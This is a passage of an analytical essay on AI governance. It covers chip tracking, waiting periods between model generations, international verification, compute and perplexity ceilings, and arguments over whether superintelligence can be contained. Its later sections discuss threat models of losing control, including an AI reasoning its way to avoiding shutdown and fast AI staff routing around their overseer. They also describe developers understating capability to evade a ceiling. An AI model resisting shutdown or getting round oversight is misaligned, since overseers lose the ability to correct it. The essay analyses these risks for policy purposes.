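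Governments can track chips through sales records and inspections, and a chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server would send it a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km of the server. But anyone who extracted the key could have a device elsewhere answer in the chip's place.

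Tracking chips is probably more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Tracking would miss chips that a country made for itself and many chips sold before the rules began. Export controls also do not cover chips that a foreign company rents abroad, so the US government added restrictions on renting in November.

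Better algorithms weaken export controls too. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a country with a tenth of the compute needed to train today's best model could train an equally capable one after about two years. The best models would have improved by then, so the controls might preserve a lead without keeping any particular capability out of reach.

### A wait between generations

A waiting period restricts how developers use a newly trained model without limiting their compute. Anthropic's trial lasts 14 days, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Mynavi News reports that the responsible agency could extend the wait under his proposal. During the 14 days of its trial, Anthropic may still use a new model for safety and security work if it has judged the model safe for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports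 that Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

An invented example shows how much difference the length makes. Suppose the first generation takes 120 days, and each one takes 20% less time than the last because better models do faster research. The first *n* generations then take

600 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) days

and 18 are complete by day 590. If each generation also has to wait 75 days before it can help build the next, the total becomes

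600 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) + 75*n* days

and only three are complete by then, counting a generation as complete once its wait is over. The wait matters most when development is fastest. It lengthens the first generation from 120 days to 195, and the eighteenth from less than three days to 78.

This calculation assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait. Amodei hasn't proposed that, and older models could carry on with the research. Suppose every generation requires the same amount of research and each model works 25% faster than the one before. The number of generations complete by day 590 would be:

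| Waiting period | If work stops during the wait | If older models continue the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 |
| 14 days | 7 | 10 |
| 60 days | 3 | 6 |
| 75 days | 3 | 6 |
| 90 days | 3 | 5 |
| 270 days | 1 | 2 |

A 75-day wait removes two-thirds of the generations, even with older models at work. Anthropic's 14-day wait would remove a little under half, but it would be too short to correct a fault that took 60 days to find and fix.

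If each new model had to wait 75 days while older models kept working, the developer would be finishing new models less than 75 days apart from around day 460. Reviewers would then have to study two or more at once. A law could prevent this by forbidding a developer to finish training another frontier model while its last one was still waiting.

The last row of the table corresponds to an option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it for AI research. The rule would also have little downside if sceptics are right about self-improvement, since new models would then be only slightly better researchers than old ones.

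### How a waiting period could leak

All these figures are based on a steady flow of research, but developers could save up progress during a wait. People and older models could test hundreds of ideas in small experiments, then use the best ones in the next large run as soon as the wait ended. If small experiments produce most of the progress, the wait would change the timing of new models more than their quality.

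The exemption for safety research could also help developers build better models. If a new model improved the tools for monitoring experiments, it would help every researcher who runs experiments, not only those working on safety. Regulators could require companies to publish the exempt work, as the AI Futures Project suggests for its safety minimum, but companies couldn't safely publish every flaw in their security.

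The definition of a frontier model matters just as much. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the trial applies to "each model that advances the frontier". A company could release five upgrades, each 4% better than the last and too small to count, and end up with a model 22% better without ever having to wait. To prevent this, a regulator could compare each model with the last one that had to wait. It would also need to define when training ends, because an unfinished model may already be better at research than its predecessor.

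Inspectors would then have to decide whether an engineer who asked the new model to fix a program was doing AI research or ordinary product work. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference by studying records of how companies use their models. A large automated research project would probably be easier to identify than occasional advice to an engineer.

Somebody also has to punish violations. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison between evaluators at Anthropic and bank regulators, because banks listen to regulators under threat of serious government penalties. Karpf's longer version of the argument, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed how to regulate it. This is a good reason not to rely on a voluntary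 wait, but it doesn't count against the same wait if it is required by law and backed by penalties.

### Agreements between countries

An American law wouldn't bind developers in China. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months in the summer of 2026. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. By that estimate, the United States could gain about a year by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement might gain years or decades.

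AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement in detail. In the scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the post announcing it, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) expect that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

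*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which countries declare their computing facilities and temporarily stop all new training, while existing models stay in use. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. If one country dislikes another's research, the two can discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Model weights stay private so that terrorists and covert projects can't use them.

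Inspectors would need to confirm that a data centre was running only existing models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. The operator would commit to those records in advance, and inspectors would check a random sample in an isolated facility to keep secrets from leaking. A sample of 300 records would include at least one false record about 95% of the time if 1% were false, but would almost certainly include none if only one in a million were. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large training run than at catching a few small experiments.

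*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion at first, and would later add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. These estimates make monitoring look affordable, but it would have to work even against a government trying to defeat it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks rules for some AI activities are workable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons. A deal could therefore cover training in data centres long before it covered military drones.

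Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised) want a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict some research and track chips until people could develop superintelligence safely. The research restrictions are meant to slow algorithmic progress, which makes a cap on training runs less effective. But they are harder to enforce than the cap, because people can do research with a few chips or a whiteboard.

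| Design | What it limits | How inspectors check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to pace the US frontier* | How companies use compute, the age of models used in research, or estimated risk | Auditors inside companies | It doesn't bind China |
| Layered research limits | Total research compute, with a tax below the cap and a cap on single runs | Records of how companies use their chips | Better algorithms achieve more within the limits |
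| *AI 2040* | All training at first, then whatever research countries agree to ban | Published research and monitored data centres | A great deal of hardware exists if the deal fails |
| Draft treaty | Training runs and some research | Tracked chips and inspections | It has to last until superintelligence is safe, and nobody knows when that will be |

The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a long halt because it expects any agreement to end eventually. It points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after about 30 years. If a halt collapsed before anyone had learned to control advanced AI, the race to build it would resume. Under Plan A, researchers could study more capable models while the agreement lasted. The group is sympathetic to a halt, though, and accepts that it would be better if the agreement were stable and if more capable models were dangerous or did little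 to help safety research.

It gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The countries' present agreements, a dialogue and an incident channel, fall far short of monitored data centres.

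### The costs of slowing down

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI progress is that it would delay the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A one-year slowdown that caused ten million deaths by delaying treatments would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point, even counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Someone who considered extinction very unlikely, or thought that a slowdown would do little to prevent it, could reasonably oppose a slowdown.

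The delay to medicine might also be shorter than the delay to AI. Semafor argues that existing models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, since companies have barely begun to use them. Rules that push compute towards customers would speed up adoption. If clinical trials are holding up a treatment, a 75-day wait in AI research may hardly affect it.

Slowing down can also concentrate power, although fast progress can do the same. Inspectors and licensing officials would gain influence over a valuable industry, and large companies could meet the rules more easily than small ones. According to the paper proposing the draft treaty, the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but fewer than the current path does. The effect also depends on the details of the rules. If companies could keep improving models that nobody outside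 could use, their advantage over everyone else would grow. Requiring them to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers would at least widen access to the models they already had.

A long slowdown could also make later progress much faster. If the world's stock of chips tripled every year during a five-year pause in training, developers would have 243 times as much compute when it ended. In the Forethought essay *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calls this unused potential "dry tinder". If an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, he argues, making it faster can't make matters much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, stockpiled chips could cause it. He also warns that a country that broke the deal could immediately gain by using software techniques the deal had banned, and that more countries and companies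 would be able to do so each year.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, where they would be vulnerable to the American army, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where they would be vulnerable to the Chinese army. In Davidson's account, the American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Each side would expect to lose its chips if the deal collapsed.

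This might discourage cheating, but it would make each economy depend on a rival's goodwill, and a false alarm could do enormous damage. A country with hidden chips could also still use the published algorithms after the data centres were gone. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that the collapse of a deal seems both more dangerous and more underrated than covert projects. A pause on making chips would leave fewer of them available if a deal collapsed, but it would also slow the spread of existing AI and give safety researchers less compute.

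Finally, the country that slows down could lose its lead. Suppose, in the example of the 75-day wait, a rival starts a year later, improves at the same rate and never waits. If the leader stops work during each wait, the rival completes its fifth generation first, on about day 768. If the leader's older models continue the research, the leader is still well ahead at that point. A country with a one-year lead could therefore keep it under some versions of the rule but not others.

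The AI Futures Project suggests that, because of the risk of theft, the United States could end up with a larger lead by slowing capabilities and rushing to improve security than by racing.

### Building the option first

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) say they think the risks of automated research are serious but poorly understood, and that slowing down could forfeit large benefits. They want the government to decide in advance which research activities would be dangerous and at what point. If developers crossed one of those thresholds, policy would encourage them to move staff and compute to other work, such as safety research or new uses for existing models. Progress under this policy could still be much faster than it is today.

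Most of their 23 recommendations would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. These include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Government and industry would develop verification technology together and build a data centre that outsiders could fully inspect. The US government would also use its dialogue with China to prepare guidelines and verification measures. None of these steps would slow AI development now, so they would be much easier to adopt than a cap.

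Some critics think this is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, which would limit how capable AI could become as well as how fast it improved. The AI Futures Project also wants stronger measures, though its members disagreed in the summer about whether to start slowing aggressively at once. They all thought it would be good to start by the time an Automated Coder arrived, and they wanted the government to begin testing moderate limits immediately.

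Trials would also reveal problems that planning can't. A government could require a 5% safety share for six months and find out whether auditors could enforce it and whether the published research was any good. The AI Futures Project believes that the United States could impose a simple pause with almost no preparation, by requiring companies to use all their compute for customers. But preparation would make any slowdown more effective and reduce its downsides, and an agreement with China would depend on inspection equipment that takes time to develop. If the government waited for clear proof of danger before preparing, the simple pause might be the only option ready.

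## Limits on how capable AI may become

A speed limit only postpones superintelligence, whereas a ceiling would make developers stop at a chosen level of capability, however much time they had.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argued that Amodei's September essay amounted to slowing to about 50 km/h, although the driver needs to stop the car. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he revised that speed to 85 km/h.

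A driver in fog is safe at a speed that lets her stop within the distance she can see. Similarly, slowing AI development may be enough if there are clear warning signs of danger and developers can stop in time. If there are no warning signs, only stopping is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in late November that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This suggests that developers' ability to see danger ahead is fairly limited.

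A ceiling would also change the race between developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes risks because a rival might overtake it. If nobody may pass a certain level, a developer that reaches it a few months late loses only a few months of sales, which is a much weaker reason to neglect safety. But rivals would catch up while the leader waited, so developers would be nearly tied when the ceiling was raised. In the model, developers take few precautions when leads are small, so raising the ceiling could restart the race under the most dangerous conditions.

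### A ban until conditions hold

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

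The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults, of whom 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. A campaign group chose the questions, and most respondents had probably thought little about the subject, but the wording would have to be very slanted to account for a gap that wide.

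It is unclear what would satisfy the statement's conditions. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone was allowed to build it, so their evidence would have to come from weaker systems. The AI Security Institute doubts that present methods will carry over to stronger ones. Drug companies face a similar burden of proof, but they can first test a new drug on a few hundred volunteers. A ban on these terms might last for decades, which many signatories would accept. The requirement for public buy-in would also let people refuse superintelligence even if scientists considered it safe.

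### A fixed cap on compute

Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had proposed a more definite ceiling seven months earlier. He would cap the total compute that goes into any AI model's output at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP a second. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP a second. He estimated that 10^18 FLOP a second corresponds to about 1,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips then in common use, so the cap on speed would allow roughly 100,000 of them.

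One cap addresses the danger that an AI could become too powerful, and the other addresses the danger that it could operate too fast for people to keep up. When Aguirre wrote, no model had used as much as 10^27 FLOP, so a cap at that level would not have affected existing models.

Aguirre chose compute partly because a prohibition needs a precise definition. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. This matters because he thinks it is dangerous to build a system before deciding whether it is safe enough to use. By then the developer has spent a fortune and wants to recover the money, and somebody may leak or steal the system.

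He admits that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Unless the caps were quite low, they probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, which is partly why he also wants strict liability. The caps would also get harder to enforce over time. He cites an estimate that the cost of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, hardware that cost $100 million would cost less than $3 million after ten years, and many more organisations could afford to exceed the caps.

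Aguirre doesn't insist that his ceiling be permanent. People might later allow some controllable form of AGI, or even decide that machines would run the world better, but he wants any such decision to follow scientific understanding and a global discussion.

### OpenAI's movable limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a ceiling that depends on people's own abilities. Their argument, set out in order, has five premises:

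1. People should remain in control of their future.
2. They may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned.
3. They will be able to direct more capable AI as safety techniques and human abilities improve.
4. A developer that is careful alone loses ground to less careful ones.
5. Developers can measure capability well enough to agree on thresholds.

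OpenAI concludes that developers should adopt a shared limit on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and should show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so the company wants the first threshold to depend on how well models can be monitored. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

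The premise that careful developers lose ground is fairly weak for short delays, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in 2026 and remained competitive. It is more plausible for a ceiling on capability that might last years.

The claim about perfectly aligned AI is more surprising, because people often keep control over experts whose decisions they don't fully understand. A patient can't judge each of her surgeon's decisions, and the board of a company developing an antibiotic may not understand its chemists. But the patient knows what result she wants and can usually tell whether she got it. She can ask another surgeon who has no stake in the first one's advice. Surgeons can also lose their licences, and they work slowly enough for her to change her mind before the operation.

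Some of these safeguards would fail with a superintelligence. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose staff all work 100 times as fast as she does, so they complete about two years of work between weekly meetings. In his more extreme comparison, a fern could not control General Motors even if the bylaws required the company to obey the fern. He also cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, which roughly means that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system has ways to vary.

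These comparisons are less convincing when the system is perfectly aligned. A passenger can direct a taxi with two words because the driver wants to take her where she wants to go. People, unlike ferns, can also state their wishes, ask for explanations and refuse. An aligned superintelligence could slow down whenever they asked.

But people would still be choosing between plans based on the AI's own summaries. In a 1982 experiment, 18% of participants preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when researchers described the results as survival rates, and 44% did when they described the same results as death rates. Even a superintelligence whose only goal was to help would have to choose between true descriptions, and its choice would quite often determine the decision. OpenAI's claim therefore seems right in a narrower form, which is that people could keep the power to reject a plan while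 losing the ability to know when they should.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a yardstick for these limits eight days earlier. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

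perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*) / *N*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing between eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, so a perfect score is 0. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures convert as follows:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
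|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text about ten billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

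Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

A limit on perplexity wouldn't loosen as pre-training became more efficient, as a compute cap would, because a better algorithm also lowers perplexity. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the reactions. Developers can also often predict a model's perplexity before training it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 using much smaller runs, so they could avoid passing the limit by accident.

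### Why the scores are hard to compare

Developers divide text into tokens differently, so two models that predict text equally well can have different log-perplexities. Suppose two models each give a 1,600-byte file a probability of e^−400. If one divides the file into 500 tokens, its log-perplexity is 400/500, or 0.8. If the other divides it into 400, its log-perplexity is 1.0. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is roughly the gap between a recent model and GPT-3.5.

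Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which would give both models 0.36. Microsoft has already published a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could do this because it uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test text, which Suleyman calls a special case. Even OpenAI's chart may mix two tokenisers, since OpenAI changed tokenisers after GPT-4.

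The choice of text also matters. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. This prevents contamination, where a model remembers answers it saw in training. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

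A ceiling would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat. Developers competing on a leaderboard want low perplexity, and having test texts in the training data helps them get it. Under a ceiling, they would want their models to look less capable. A company could leave most code out of pre-training, score poorly enough to stay under the ceiling, and teach the model to program afterwards. An independent tester with secret texts on many subjects could make this much harder, but would need access to the model's probabilities after pre-training and before any further training.

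### What perplexity misses

OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure advances made outside pre-training. Letting a model reason step by step, use a browser or run code makes it drastically more capable without changing its perplexity. Much of the reward-based training after pre-training also adds abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

This is a serious gap. Mowshowitz points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at about GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built reasoning models and useful coding agents. Pachocki would answer that later training mainly draws out abilities already latent in the base model. That may be true, but nobody knew in 2023 how much was latent in GPT-4.

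Aguirre's caps cover part of this gap because they count the compute a model uses when it runs. A limit that combined compute and perplexity would be harder to get around than one based on either alone. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

No model can predict text perfectly, so there is also a floor on error, though its level is unknown. If the floor were 0.60, moving from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half the avoidable error, and removing half of what remains would take a model only to 0.65. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so measurement errors, like the limit itself, would matter most there. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is itself a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data.

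Nobody knows at which score AI becomes dangerous, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki accepts that the capabilities were hard to predict, and sees this as a reason to agree on a limit before developers reach unfamiliar scores. His argument assumes that lower perplexity produces the new capabilities, but Mowshowitz suspects that some of the correlation arises only because everything about AI improves over time.

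### Smarter than which people?

Aguirre objects to the phrase "human-level AI" because it leaves open which humans and which abilities. OpenAI's limit, which is defined relative to people, has the same problem. A model can solve open problems in mathematics and still fail to design a useful test of AI, as METR found when it asked models to design one. A limit on a model's average ability could permit a system that is superhuman at hacking and poor at everything else. Existing models would already exceed a limit based on their best ability.

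Perplexity can't show whether AI capability will stop at human level, because it doesn't measure performance relative to people. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research found that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, so GPT-3 was already above human level on this measure.

Altman and Brockman would also let the limit rise as human capabilities grow, but they don't specify whether those capabilities include what people can do with AI. Suppose AI is allowed to be at most twice as good at research as the best human team, and each new model makes teams that use it 50% better. If AI-assisted work counts, the limit would rise by 50% with every generation, and a developer whose models improved no faster than that would never reach it. Measuring people without AI would avoid this, but it would make the limit nearly fixed.

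### Who would set the ceiling

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a similar complaint from Reuters about Pachocki's monitoring milestone. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but don't explain how society would decide.

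Amodei opposes a full stop to AI development, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Still, the legislation he wants would come close to an adjustable limit on capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A qualified agency would set the thresholds and could block the training or deployment of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. He does not say what the thresholds should be. The agency he has in mind is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It would need far more money to judge every frontier model.

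Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their leaders' summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims: AI that people can correct when it goes wrong, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None of these limits how capable AI may become, though the ability to notice a fault and step in could serve as a condition for raising such a limit. Pachocki's avalanche might have begun by the time of the summit. Any such agreement would also need the support of Trump, who has dismissed guardrails on AI.

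Developers could act sooner, and some have at least welcomed OpenAI's figures. Suleyman supports publishing scores, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks perplexity is a natural measure for setting limits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Anthropic had published no scores when Mowshowitz wrote. He thinks securities law may prevent it from publishing any until 14 December, when the quiet period after its flotation ends.

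Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wishes there were "someone who could do something about it". OpenAI could indeed publish a capability score and promise not to exceed it until its monitoring improves. If it fears falling behind, it could make the promise binding only if named rivals make the same one.

### Cures and cheats

A slowdown only delays AI's benefits, but a permanent ceiling rules out any that require a more capable system. The size of that loss depends on what AI can do below the ceiling. Aguirre thinks powerful tools could deliver nearly everything people want from AGI, and some of the best scientific AI would fit easily under his caps. AlphaFold, for instance, took far less than a thousandth of his 10^27 FLOP limit to train. But ageing and other problems that span many fields might need a more general system,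 so the loss could still be large. A movable ceiling would reduce the loss only if researchers could meet the conditions for raising it.

A ceiling could also reward cheating, because a developer that secretly passed it would have no law-abiding competitors at its level. If the ceiling is defined by perplexity, cheating is difficult to detect from outside, since a data centre training a forbidden model may look the same as one training a permitted model. A perplexity ceiling is better suited to companies that already admit evaluators. Between hostile states, a compute cap has the advantage that inspectors can look for chips. Open-weight models add another difficulty, because anyone could download the weights of a model released just below the limit and keep training it.

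Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and a limit on American developers alone would make that more likely. Aguirre replies that superintelligence would give no government an advantage, because none could control it and China's rulers would lose power along with everyone else. His plan requires the United States and China each to reach that conclusion independently before signing an agreement. If either government believed it could control a superintelligence, it would have a strong incentive to cheat.

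## Directing systems more capable than people

The fourth premise of the argument against steering is that people cannot direct systems more capable than themselves. If that is true of every system anyone could build, safety research can't help, and people who want to stay in charge will have to stop development before it produces such systems. If it is true only of the systems developers know how to build today, more time and better research might lead to more capable systems that people can direct.

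### A proof from the halting problem

Some computer scientists think mathematics settles the matter. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, start from the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harmful programs would be such a procedure:

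1. Suppose someone has a checker that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Pick any program *T* that can't affect the outside world while it runs.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* and then, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if *T* stops and harms nobody if *T* runs forever. Checking the new program for harm therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
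5. This works for every *T*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so no such checker exists.

For example, *T* could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and the new program could have a laboratory robot release a toxin if *T* finds one. A perfect checker would have to determine whether such a number exists, which mathematicians had been trying to do since 1742.

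Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Nobody could check such a system perfectly, so they conclude that nobody could contain it.

The proof is sound, but it requires containment to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The laboratory manager only needs to keep the toxin from escaping. She can refuse any program that includes a command to release it, without knowing anything about prime numbers. She will turn away some programs that would never have reached that command, but no toxin will escape. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's result doesn't rule out an algorithm that gives answers for some programs. A cautious checker can block all the others.

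People can also settle particular cases by hard work. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how unpredictable even tiny programs are with machines that have only five internal states. In 2016, mathematicians believed that about 40 of these machines would never stop but couldn't prove it. In 2024, an online group of amateurs and professionals settled every remaining case, although no general method for such problems can exist.

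Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They point out that engineers already prove some software safe, for instance in train scheduling, but only by restricting the programs and their inputs. They argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty couldn't operate under such restrictions. This is a better objection than the theorem, though it is a judgement about engineering. Engineers might be able to prove that a laboratory robot will never open a certain valve, but nobody knows how to write a formula for "this advice will not hurt anyone", let alone prove that a large neural network satisfies it.

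Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, and that any explanation simple enough for people to follow will leave out some of the reasons for the system's behavior. He also thinks people have to trade control for safety. Suppose a passenger tells a driverless car to stop. If it stops at once in the middle of a motorway, she is in control but may die. If it interprets her order as a request for a toilet and drives to the next services, she is safer but depends on the car's interpretation. If it takes her to a gym because she needs the exercise, she is no longer in control.

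The trade-off exists, but a passenger gives up very little control when her car pulls over at the first safe place. Exact prediction may not be necessary either. A beginner who can't predict a chess champion's moves can still predict that the champion will win, and can stop playing. Yampolskiy is more persuasive when he argues that people who want to build superintelligence should have to show they can control it.

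### Control Inversion

Aguirre's argument in *Control Inversion* (2025) relies less on theorems. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people would lose these abilities:

- Control sets people against a faster and more capable opponent. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so an AI told to reduce pollution would have a reason to avoid being switched off.
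- Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people's control to mean much.
- Competition pushes companies and governments to hand over decisions, whatever the risks.

Aguirre returns to his chief executive, whose staff now live 50 times as fast as she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, they experience 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. As Clark (2025) describes it in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but can't wait weeks for each decision, so they find ways around her and gradually transfer her authority to themselves. Clark, who helped found Anthropic, calls the argument "quite persuasive".

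The staff could still wait for her. A board could forbid them to sign any large contract without her approval, and the company would then make its largest decisions only as fast as she could review them. This rule is hard to keep when a competitor doesn't have one. The argument from speed therefore depends heavily on the argument from competition, and rules that applied to every competitor would weaken both. Such rules wouldn't help against a system that was actively working against its owners.

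Conitzer's *Ant-Aligned Humans* examines whether loss of control would matter much if the system always did what people wanted. It imagines humans who do whatever ants would want, as ants understand it. In one version, the humans fail to keep a disease from spreading, although they could have learnt how to stop it. A superintelligence that only carried out people's present wishes might waste most of its ability in the same way. If it instead acted on concepts people don't have, they couldn't check its choices.

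Aguirre accepts that developers might be able to build a controllable superintelligence from formally verified systems, with extreme care and gradual increases in capability, but he thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. In a note to *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he also concedes that the formal results on control are less thorough than those in pure mathematics.

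### Machines that are unsure what people want

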